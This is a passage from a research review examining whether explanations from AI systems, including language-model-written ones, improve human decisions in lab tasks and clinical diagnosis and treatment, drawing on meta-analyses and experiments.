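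Few experiments met this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information, and three of those did so in only some conditions. Only seven judged answers by the same rule they used to pay participants.

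The other studies can still measure the behavioural value of explanations if they assign explanations at random. If accuracy rises, researchers can conclude that the explanations raised it, but not that the less accurate group was biased.

One objection is that doctors bring their own knowledge and don't need to be told how common sepsis is. Hullman and colleagues reply that if participants aren't told this, the experiment also tests whether their beliefs match the researchers' data. They suggest recording participants' own predictions first and treating these as part of the available information. The reply is convincing for experiments that change the mix of cases. If one in twenty patients on a doctor's ward has sepsis but half of those in the experiment do, her well-founded caution about alerts will look like under-reliance unless someone tells her about the difference.

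### Limits of the framework

*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) concedes that real people lack the ideal agent's complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited cognitive capacity, but defends the ideal agent as an upper bound. A low bound is therefore more informative than a high one. If even the ideal agent would gain little, no explanation of the input can greatly help people who already make sensible use of the base rate. If she would gain a lot, the gain may still be more than any person could achieve.

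The ceiling is also hard to estimate for images and text. Every X-ray is different, so an agent who had memorised the outcome for each one in the data would always be right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs into clusters. They choose the grouping that gives the ideal agent the highest score, as long as her score on new data is nearly as good. The estimate then depends on how the clustering method measures similarity. They acknowledge that the result may no longer be a ceiling for people who see the original inputs. In both re-analysed experiments, participants read the full reviews and could have noticed details that the clusters lost.

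Someone also has to supply the utilities. Doctors may disagree about how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are as bad as one missed case of sepsis, and the answer may differ between patients. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for different thresholds (the probability of sepsis at which a doctor would start treatment). If one explanation is worth more than another at every threshold, it is worth more whatever the utilities are. The researchers also propose reporting the lowest value across all thresholds, but a hospital would need to restrict the range first. Otherwise the lowest value would always be zero, because no information can improve the decision at a threshold of 0% or 100%.

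Finally, the framework scores each decision against a true state. A welfare agency doesn't know that state for claims it never investigates, and for some purposes of explanation it is unclear what the state would be. We could treat contestability as a decision task by asking whether the woman with the shared bank account appeals when the agency has its facts wrong, but this would leave out her claim to be given reasons even if an appeal would fail. The framework also averages scores over all cases, so an explanation that helps most claimants slightly could score higher than one that lets a few wrongly accused people clear their names.

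## Do explanations improve decisions in experiments?

On everyday tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or judging the price of a used car, people usually decide about as well with a system's advice alone as with advice and an explanation. When explanations raise accuracy, they do so mostly by leading people to follow the system more often, which helps if the system is better at the task than they are. A few experiments have found larger benefits, and researchers disagree about why.

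### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the system alone, and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measures of performance.

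The effect size, Hedges' g, is roughly

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

with a correction for small samples. A positive value means complementary performance. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so person and system together did worse than the better of the two. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the loss would be 2.3 points. Compared with people alone, however, the average was 0.64. This second comparison matters more where the law requires a person to decide, because leaving the decision to the system isn't an option.

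Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| Person and system together, compared with | With explanations (142 effect sizes) | Without explanations (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| The person alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

Whether people or the system were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system again 73%, and the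 two together 90%. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the system is wrong. If so, an explanation has to make up for people's lack of skill in the cases where they most need the system.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations, but their evidence is too indirect to support this. They compare experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and those with explanations may have used different tasks or weaker systems. They also group different kinds of explanation together, such as heatmaps and paragraphs of prose, although the results varied enormously between experiments.

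### Explanations compared with advice alone

Other meta-analyses have directly tested whether explanations improve decisions more than advice alone. Schemmer and colleagues found no additional benefit in 2022. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people classified things better with advice and explanations than without support, but that the explanations were not the main reason. A newer synthesis of research on explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), reports a small average gain from adding explanations to advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

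Explanations produced almost no gain in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Besides the book and beer reviews, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The system was about as accurate as the people, so each had a fair chance of correcting the other's mistakes. Together they achieved complementary performance, but they did no better with explanations than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Because the people and the system were about equally accurate, the extra right and wrong decisions roughly cancelled out. Earlier experiments had mostly used systems that were much more accurate than the participants, so deference alone could raise accuracy, as it did with Lai and Tan's random heatmaps.

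### When should an explanation help?

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the advice is right. Explaining how the system reached its answer isn't enough. If a system draws a route out of a maze, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But if it marks the words that made a hotel review look fake, a reader still can't tell whether the reviewer stayed there. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the method of explanation. If they are right, we should expect disappointing results from experiments on explanations.

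Fok and Weld's account seems too strict as a general rule, because in the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues, people can benefit from an explanation without verifying anything. If an explanation helps someone see that a review is 60% likely to be fake when she had thought 40%, her best answer changes, although she still can't be sure of it. Verification is the extreme case in which the probability moves to 0 or 1. The account may still describe the experiments well, because explanations that offered only weak hints have rarely helped people tell right advice from wrong.

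People may not check advice even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. Suppose a right answer earns 12 cents, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on reliance, and the advice is wrong a quarter of the time. Perfect checking is then worth at most an average of 3 cents per case, so many people will sensibly accept the advice without checking it.

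Five experiments with 731 people in total used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance when they make a system's answer easier to check. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because tracing a drawn route took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to read helped less, and people over-relied less when a correct answer paid more. If this account is right, many experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking much easier. But a maze is about as easy to check as a task can be, so the results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, not that they often will.

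Buçinca and two colleagues proposed a different remedy in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely think about each piece of advice and instead adopt a general rule about when to follow the system. To interrupt this habit, their "cognitive forcing" designs made people decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an organisation that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey would probably reject the most effective ones. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

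Forcing people to think can't help if the explanation gives them nothing to check. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, any improvement will last only if catching a mistake is also worth the effort. The three accounts are therefore partly compatible, but they imply different fixes for a designer whose explanations have failed. Fok and Weld would look for another task or another kind of evidence, Vasconcelos and colleagues would make checking easier or more rewarding, and Buçinca and colleagues would change when the advice appears.

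### Evidence for and against each option

All of these designs still give the person a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes leaving it out, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The person names the possibilities she is considering, and the system shows her the evidence for and against each. If she suspects that a used car is overpriced, the system would show her its high mileage for its age as evidence for her suspicion and its expensive equipment as evidence against. She could then ask for the evidence for and against the price being reasonable.

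An ordinary explanation supports one answer, so someone who disagrees learns why the system chose that answer but gets no help examining her own view. The proposal to present evidence for two rival answers also follows from Miller's earlier work on how people explain things, since such evidence tells people why one answer might be true rather than the other. The drawback is that people have more to read and can't save time by accepting a recommendation.

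Few experiments have tested whether showing people evidence for and against each option, instead of recommending one, improves their decisions. Le, Miller and colleagues compared this approach with giving a recommendation and with giving an explanation but no recommendation. They reported in 2024 that the evidence led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the system, but slightly more under-reliance than the recommendation did. In *Beyond Recommender*, however, analysis without a recommendation helped only when the system performed poorly, so the same benefit may not appear everywhere, especially where a system is nearly always right and its answer is the most useful thing it can offer.

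### Explanations written by language models

Language models can generate fluent arguments for any answer, which might make their explanations easier to check or harder to resist. Three papers from 2026 tested such explanations on people.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. For each task, one group saw only the prediction, while three other groups also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose, which appeared word by word. Each group had 40 people, who each made 20 decisions after six practice ones.

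Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of its variation. Explanations did make people follow the predictions more. The neutral version increased this most clearly. The most persuasive version increased it less, perhaps because people found its exaggerations off-putting, and it also led to the slowest decisions.

In an exploratory analysis, the extra reliance came largely from cases where the prediction was wrong. Marusich and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations made people less discerning, but the same pattern could appear if people simply deferred more, whether or not the system was right. Suppose people alone would be right in 65% of cases, regardless of whether the system is right, and the system is right in 70%. They already agree with most of its right answers and disagree with most of its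 wrong ones, so deferring more changes a larger share of their answers when it is wrong. If an explanation makes them defer in an extra tenth of all disagreements, they will follow right advice 3.5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 6.5 points more often. Accuracy rises by half a point, which an experiment of this size could not detect.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the advice from that of the explanation by showing them in stages. Twenty-seven people each solved up to 16 visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a grid. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the system's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either a heatmap or prose by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

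| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The advice made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. People had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have limited its effect. A second experiment avoided this by showing everything at once to 100 people in five groups. People without advice solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

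The third paper, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people can use signs of disagreement within a system. The system, built on GPT-5.1, judged whether the price of a used car was reasonable, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined verdict, and others saw all three. Half of each group also saw explanations. Each person judged 16 cars. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct.

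When the model's two separate verdicts agreed, participants who could see this followed right advice in 80.0% of cases, up from 70.8%, but rejected wrong advice in only 25.0%, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have read agreement as independent confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

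Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.16, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.33. Separate verdicts had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People who got only the combined verdict judged 61.8% of the cars correctly, and people who got everything judged 66.9% correctly. Even the second group would have done better by always following the advice. The extra information led people to follow the advice more often but did not make them noticeably better at spotting the system's errors.

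### An exception: logic questions

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with LSAT questions. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions. ChatGPT-5's advice was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
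| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from following right advice more often and 8 from correcting more of the model's mistakes, so greater deference can't account for the whole gain. People who saw explanations were also more accurate than the system itself, which was right 60% of the time.

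Fok and Weld's account fits this difference between the puzzles and the logic questions. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question and may notice where it goes wrong, while a description of shapes in a grid is harder to check. On the puzzles, people with the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers. But the experts' explanations of the logic questions were also verbal arguments, and they helped much less, so the kind of task can't be the whole reason.

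The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Each person saw only four wrong answers, and there was no group without advice, so we don't know how well these people would have done alone. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which is probably a misprint. The difference in accuracy is probably too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Marusich and colleagues mention another positive result, from an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about which mushrooms to pick.

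### How far do these results apply?

The experiments suggest that people follow good advice somewhat more often when it comes with an explanation. Even with explanations, designers shouldn't expect users to catch the system's mistakes unless a test with wrong advice has shown that they do. If the system is much better than its users, following its advice more often improves their decisions.

The conclusion is weaker for people who have a stake in the decision. Marusich and colleagues paid everyone $5 regardless of their answers, and the car experiment paid a fixed £2.50, so nobody earned more by checking. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort and reward, such experiments will understate what explanations can do. Both experiments also slowed people down, one by revealing the text gradually and the other by making them look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Neither had a comparison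 group without the delay, so they don't show whether this mild form of cognitive forcing helped.

Most participants were also judging unfamiliar cases for half an hour or less. The car experiment excluded professional dealers, who might have noticed flaws in the explanations that ordinary buyers missed. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and systems worked together, but this too compares experiments that differed in many other ways.

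Practice might matter more than expertise. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked whether participants in the 74 papers in that meta-analysis had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

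When people had explanations but no feedback, people and systems together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the estimate was positive, but the interval included zero (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people need to see explanations accompany both right and wrong answers before they can recognize a bad one.

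The evidence is thin, because only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, so the two teams evidently classified some conditions differently. More importantly, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

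Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was right, and explanations still didn't raise accuracy. This counts somewhat against the idea that explanations help when people get feedback, but participants made only 26 decisions, which may be too few to learn when a language model's reasons are unreliable. A better test would randomly assign people to advice with or without explanations and with or without feedback, then compare the decisions they make after they have had time to learn. Even a positive result would apply mainly to work in which people soon find out whether they were right.

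## Do explanations help clinicians diagnose and treat?

Doctors and nurses are better able to check an explanation than the lay participants in most experiments. For example, a radiologist who sees a heatmap on a chest X-ray knows what pneumonia looks like and where it occurs. If explanations help anyone catch a system's mistakes, they should help clinicians.

Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, which improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These counts are only a rough guide, because they give small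 studies the same weight as large ones and the review defined explanations very broadly. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers chose the advice themselves instead of using a working system.

A second review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, covers 51 studies of medical images. They call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They suggest that explanations based on examples or on named medical features may improve decisions more than feature attributions, which mostly improve clinicians' opinion of the system. This may be right, but the suggestion rests largely on comparing different studies. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that directly compared explanations of single outputs, and neither found a difference in performance.

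### Can an explanation expose a biased model?

Clinicians need the most help when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These differences reflect both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, but they suggest that expertise only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as provisional because it comes from single studies or designs with serious limits.

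Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors. In their study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A model rated the likelihood of each cause, and half the clinicians also saw a heatmap as an explanation.

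Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model and 61.7% of the time with a biased one. Adding heatmaps to the biased models raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant gain. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

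This was a favourable test for the heatmaps because they highlighted regions unrelated to pneumonia. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees highlighted bones must realise that the model is responding to age, then conclude that its rating is worthless for this patient. She may instead assume that the highlighting is slightly inaccurate.

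In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) identify a related problem that they call the interpretability gap. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the highlighted part of a skin lesion contains a genuine sign of cancer, the dermatologist will assume that the model used it. But the same region might also contain a ruler or a surgical mark, which models have learned to associate with cancer. The heatmap would then confirm her view even if the model had relied on the ruler or mark.

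### Do explanations improve on a prediction alone?

To close this gap, Chanda and colleagues built a system that names the features it has found. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles), and the researchers trained a model on these annotations. For a suspected melanoma, the system might list grey patterns or thick branching lines and outline them on the image. The researchers tested it with 116 clinicians, who worked first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with both the prediction and its explanation.

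In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) compared the last two stages and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used all three stages for a different task, in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations showed similar parts of earlier images, much as a clinician might compare a scan with others she remembers.

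| Experiment | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024: balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025: balanced accuracy | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Nicolson and colleagues: average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a person identifies correctly. In both experiments with an unaided stage, the prediction made a clear difference. Adding the explanation had a significant further effect only in the 2025 melanoma experiment.

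In the 2024 experiment, the explanations changed clinicians' attitudes more than their accuracy. The researchers report that confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%, but these figures seem to be averages of the percentage change for each image, which low starting scores can inflate. The average scores rose by only about a quarter of a point, from roughly 7.5 for confidence and 6.7 for trust. Clinicians trusted high-certainty predictions no more than low-certainty ones, although the screen displayed the model's certainty. They agreed with the model slightly more often when they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, although this increase could be due to chance.

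The 2025 experiment used a more accurate model, showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, and didn't interrupt the dermatologists to ask for ratings. Any of these changes could account for the better result. The gain of 2.8 points is small, about half an image out of 16 per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse, and 22 stayed the same.

The order of the stages is a more serious problem. Everyone first diagnosed the images with predictions alone, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations. Some of the improvement may come from a second look or from practice with the task. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but practice could help even if they had forgotten every image. A comparison group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown how much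 of the improvement came from the explanations.

In the eye-tracking data, when explanations were on the screen, dermatologists' eyes stopped at about 23 points when they disagreed with the system and 17 when they agreed. Difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. But the pattern fits the earlier finding that people ask "why" after a surprise, and it suggests that dermatologists examine a wrong prediction less closely when they have made the same mistake.

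The effect of explanations varied widely among the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study, which the averages don't show. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% after, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians' estimates were less accurate with explanations than without. Those who later rated the explanations as helpful tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital might therefore do better to let clinicians turn explanations off than to choose one setting for everyone.

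With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also analysed the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real change harder to detect. The task was unusual because clinicians normally calculate fetal age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its answers.

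### Explanations written by language models

A chatbot's written medical reasoning doesn't guarantee better decisions, even though doctors can read it without learning what a heatmap means and can ask the chatbot to expand on it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

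Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group had no support. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format, either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 published cases, which each included a short description and at least one scan.

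Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without support (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no support, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% with its first choice when it gave a list. So the radiologists who saw the reasoning also saw better advice. Suppose radiologists are right in 90% of cases when the advice is right and in 30% when it is wrong. The 5-point difference between step-by-step reasoning and a plain diagnosis would then raise their accuracy by 3 points even if nobody read the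 reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they controlled statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, radiologists shown the reasoning still did better. But when they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. On those cases, radiologists with the list were right 96% of the time and those with the reasoning 94%. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases where support made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so the analysis could miss a modest benefit.

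Spitzer and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that the reasoning helped because it allowed radiologists to spot the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, since radiologists followed a wrong first choice in the list 63% to 80% of the time and a wrong diagnosis with reasoning only 30% of the time. But radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely, between 25% and 31% of the time. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better than that group because they received right advice more often and followed it somewhat more often.

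Radiologists also did not seem to judge the advice by the quality of its reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it was incorrect. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the steps. A hospital choosing between these prompts could still prefer the one that produces reasoning, since it also produces better answers.

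### Do clinicians resist bad explanations better than lay people?

Patients increasingly use the same kinds of system as their doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw the model's prediction with only its confidence, or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

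The lay people judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a nevus. The model was always right about ten of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people received the model's help.

| What lay people saw | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
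| Language model's explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's explanations had the strongest effect in both directions. They rarely included signs of disease that were absent, but they often included features that were unclear or only partly present. In one case the model mistook an atypical nevus for melanoma, and its explanation cited the uneven shape of the nevus. The lay people had little basis for doubting this explanation.

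Overall, the lay people still did best with these explanations, because the model was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanations added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the model's accuracy and people's behaviour stays the same, the two effects balance when

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. Above 58%, the explanations would raise the average and below it they would lower it. But a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Across all forms of help, lay people's accuracy rose by 11 points on nevi. Since half the images were melanomas and the overall gain was about 6 points, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point.

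The physicians had a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Help from the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe the experienced physicians as resilient because they benefited whether the model was right or wrong.

This resilience is hard to compare with the lay people's results, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly. The physicians had little accuracy to lose because they started at 11.5%, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. With help, the physicians' first answers were still right only about 33% of the time, although the model was right for roughly 79% of the images. They seem to have rejected a great deal of good advice as well as bad.

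*Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, under a new title about the "divergent impacts" of explanations. The published abstract by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gives the same numbers of participants as the preprint. The preprint's summary emphasises that physicians withstood the model's errors, while MIT's report on the published article, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, emphasises that they did best with the prediction alone and that language-model explanations raised their accuracy least. The preprint had already found that the prediction alone helped physicians most, so the versions don't conflict. The later emphasis is more useful to a clinic deciding whether to pay for the explanations.

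The timing of the advice mattered to both groups. When the model was wrong, people did worse if they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones hardly helped. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, so whether to show it first depends on how often the system is right and how harmful its errors are.

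### Treatment decisions

Most of these experiments test only diagnosis. Treatment decisions also depend on side effects, other illnesses and the patient's wishes, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether a different choice would have worked better.

The few results on treatment give no reason to expect more from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. In another experiment, on prescribing, how useful clinicians found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. In the fetal-age experiment, by contrast, clinicians' opinions and results were related.

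*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The system recommends an insulin dose for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a doctor can open a list of the ten most important reasons for the recommendation. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident. The gain in accuracy may have come from the recommended dose rather than the explanations.

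The way He and colleagues produce these reasons also raises a problem. Like LIME, their method fits a simple function to the model's behaviour. A panel of three specialists reviewed the results, and the engineers turned established medical knowledge into constraints. In outline, the method looks for the explanation that minimises

mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

where λ determines how heavily a conflict counts. The second term makes explanations more plausible, and in the researchers' tests experts judged more of them correct. But it changes only the explanation. If the model had learned to raise the dose for a medically absurd reason, the second term would push that reason out of the list, and the doctor would lose her best clue that something was wrong. This may be a sensible trade for teaching junior doctors what normally affects a dose. For finding the model's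 errors, λ should be zero.

### Validation or explanation?

Results like these have intensified a dispute about what hospitals should require before they use a system. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, who later worked on Xu's experiments, and two colleagues argued against relying on explanations of individual outputs. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere.

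External validation of the model in the 2025 melanoma experiment revealed a drop in balanced accuracy, from 86.5% on internal test images to 76.9% on images from a clinic that had contributed no training data. A dermatologist at that clinic couldn't have discovered this drop from the explanation of one lesion, however faithful it was.

Trials can also measure the effect on patients. Sánchez reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists who used an AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that the system hadn't just shifted attention from one kind of tumour to another. Researchers could learn this without establishing that the radiologists understood the software.

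Validation has to include clinicians as well as the model, because GPT-4's 92% when tested alone would have been a poor guide to how physicians performed with it. Validation also has to continue after a hospital adopts the system. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. A test before purchase could not have detected this drop, although other changes could explain it because the study was a simple before-and-after comparison.

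Defenders of explanation accept the need for validation. Chanda and colleagues, replying to Ghassemi in their 2024 paper, say that clinicians also need to understand a system's reasoning because they are ultimately responsible for the diagnosis and because models pick up misleading patterns. The second reason assumes that explanations help people find errors, and it is stronger for developers than for clinicians. Chanda and colleagues used heatmaps to check, across many images, that their model focused on the lesion and not on the surrounding skin. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to notice a similar fault one patient at a time, and they mostly failed to do so.

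The argument from accountability doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. *A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2023) calls it irresponsible to let algorithms make life-or-death choices without enough transparency and accountability. A doctor who has to justify a biopsy to a patient or a colleague needs medical reasons, not just the software's recommendation, but she can often give her own from the scan and the examination. An explanation could also make accountability less fair. If a hospital blames a doctor for missing the software's error on the grounds that a heatmap was on the screen, it holds her to a standard that most of Jabbour's participants would have failed.

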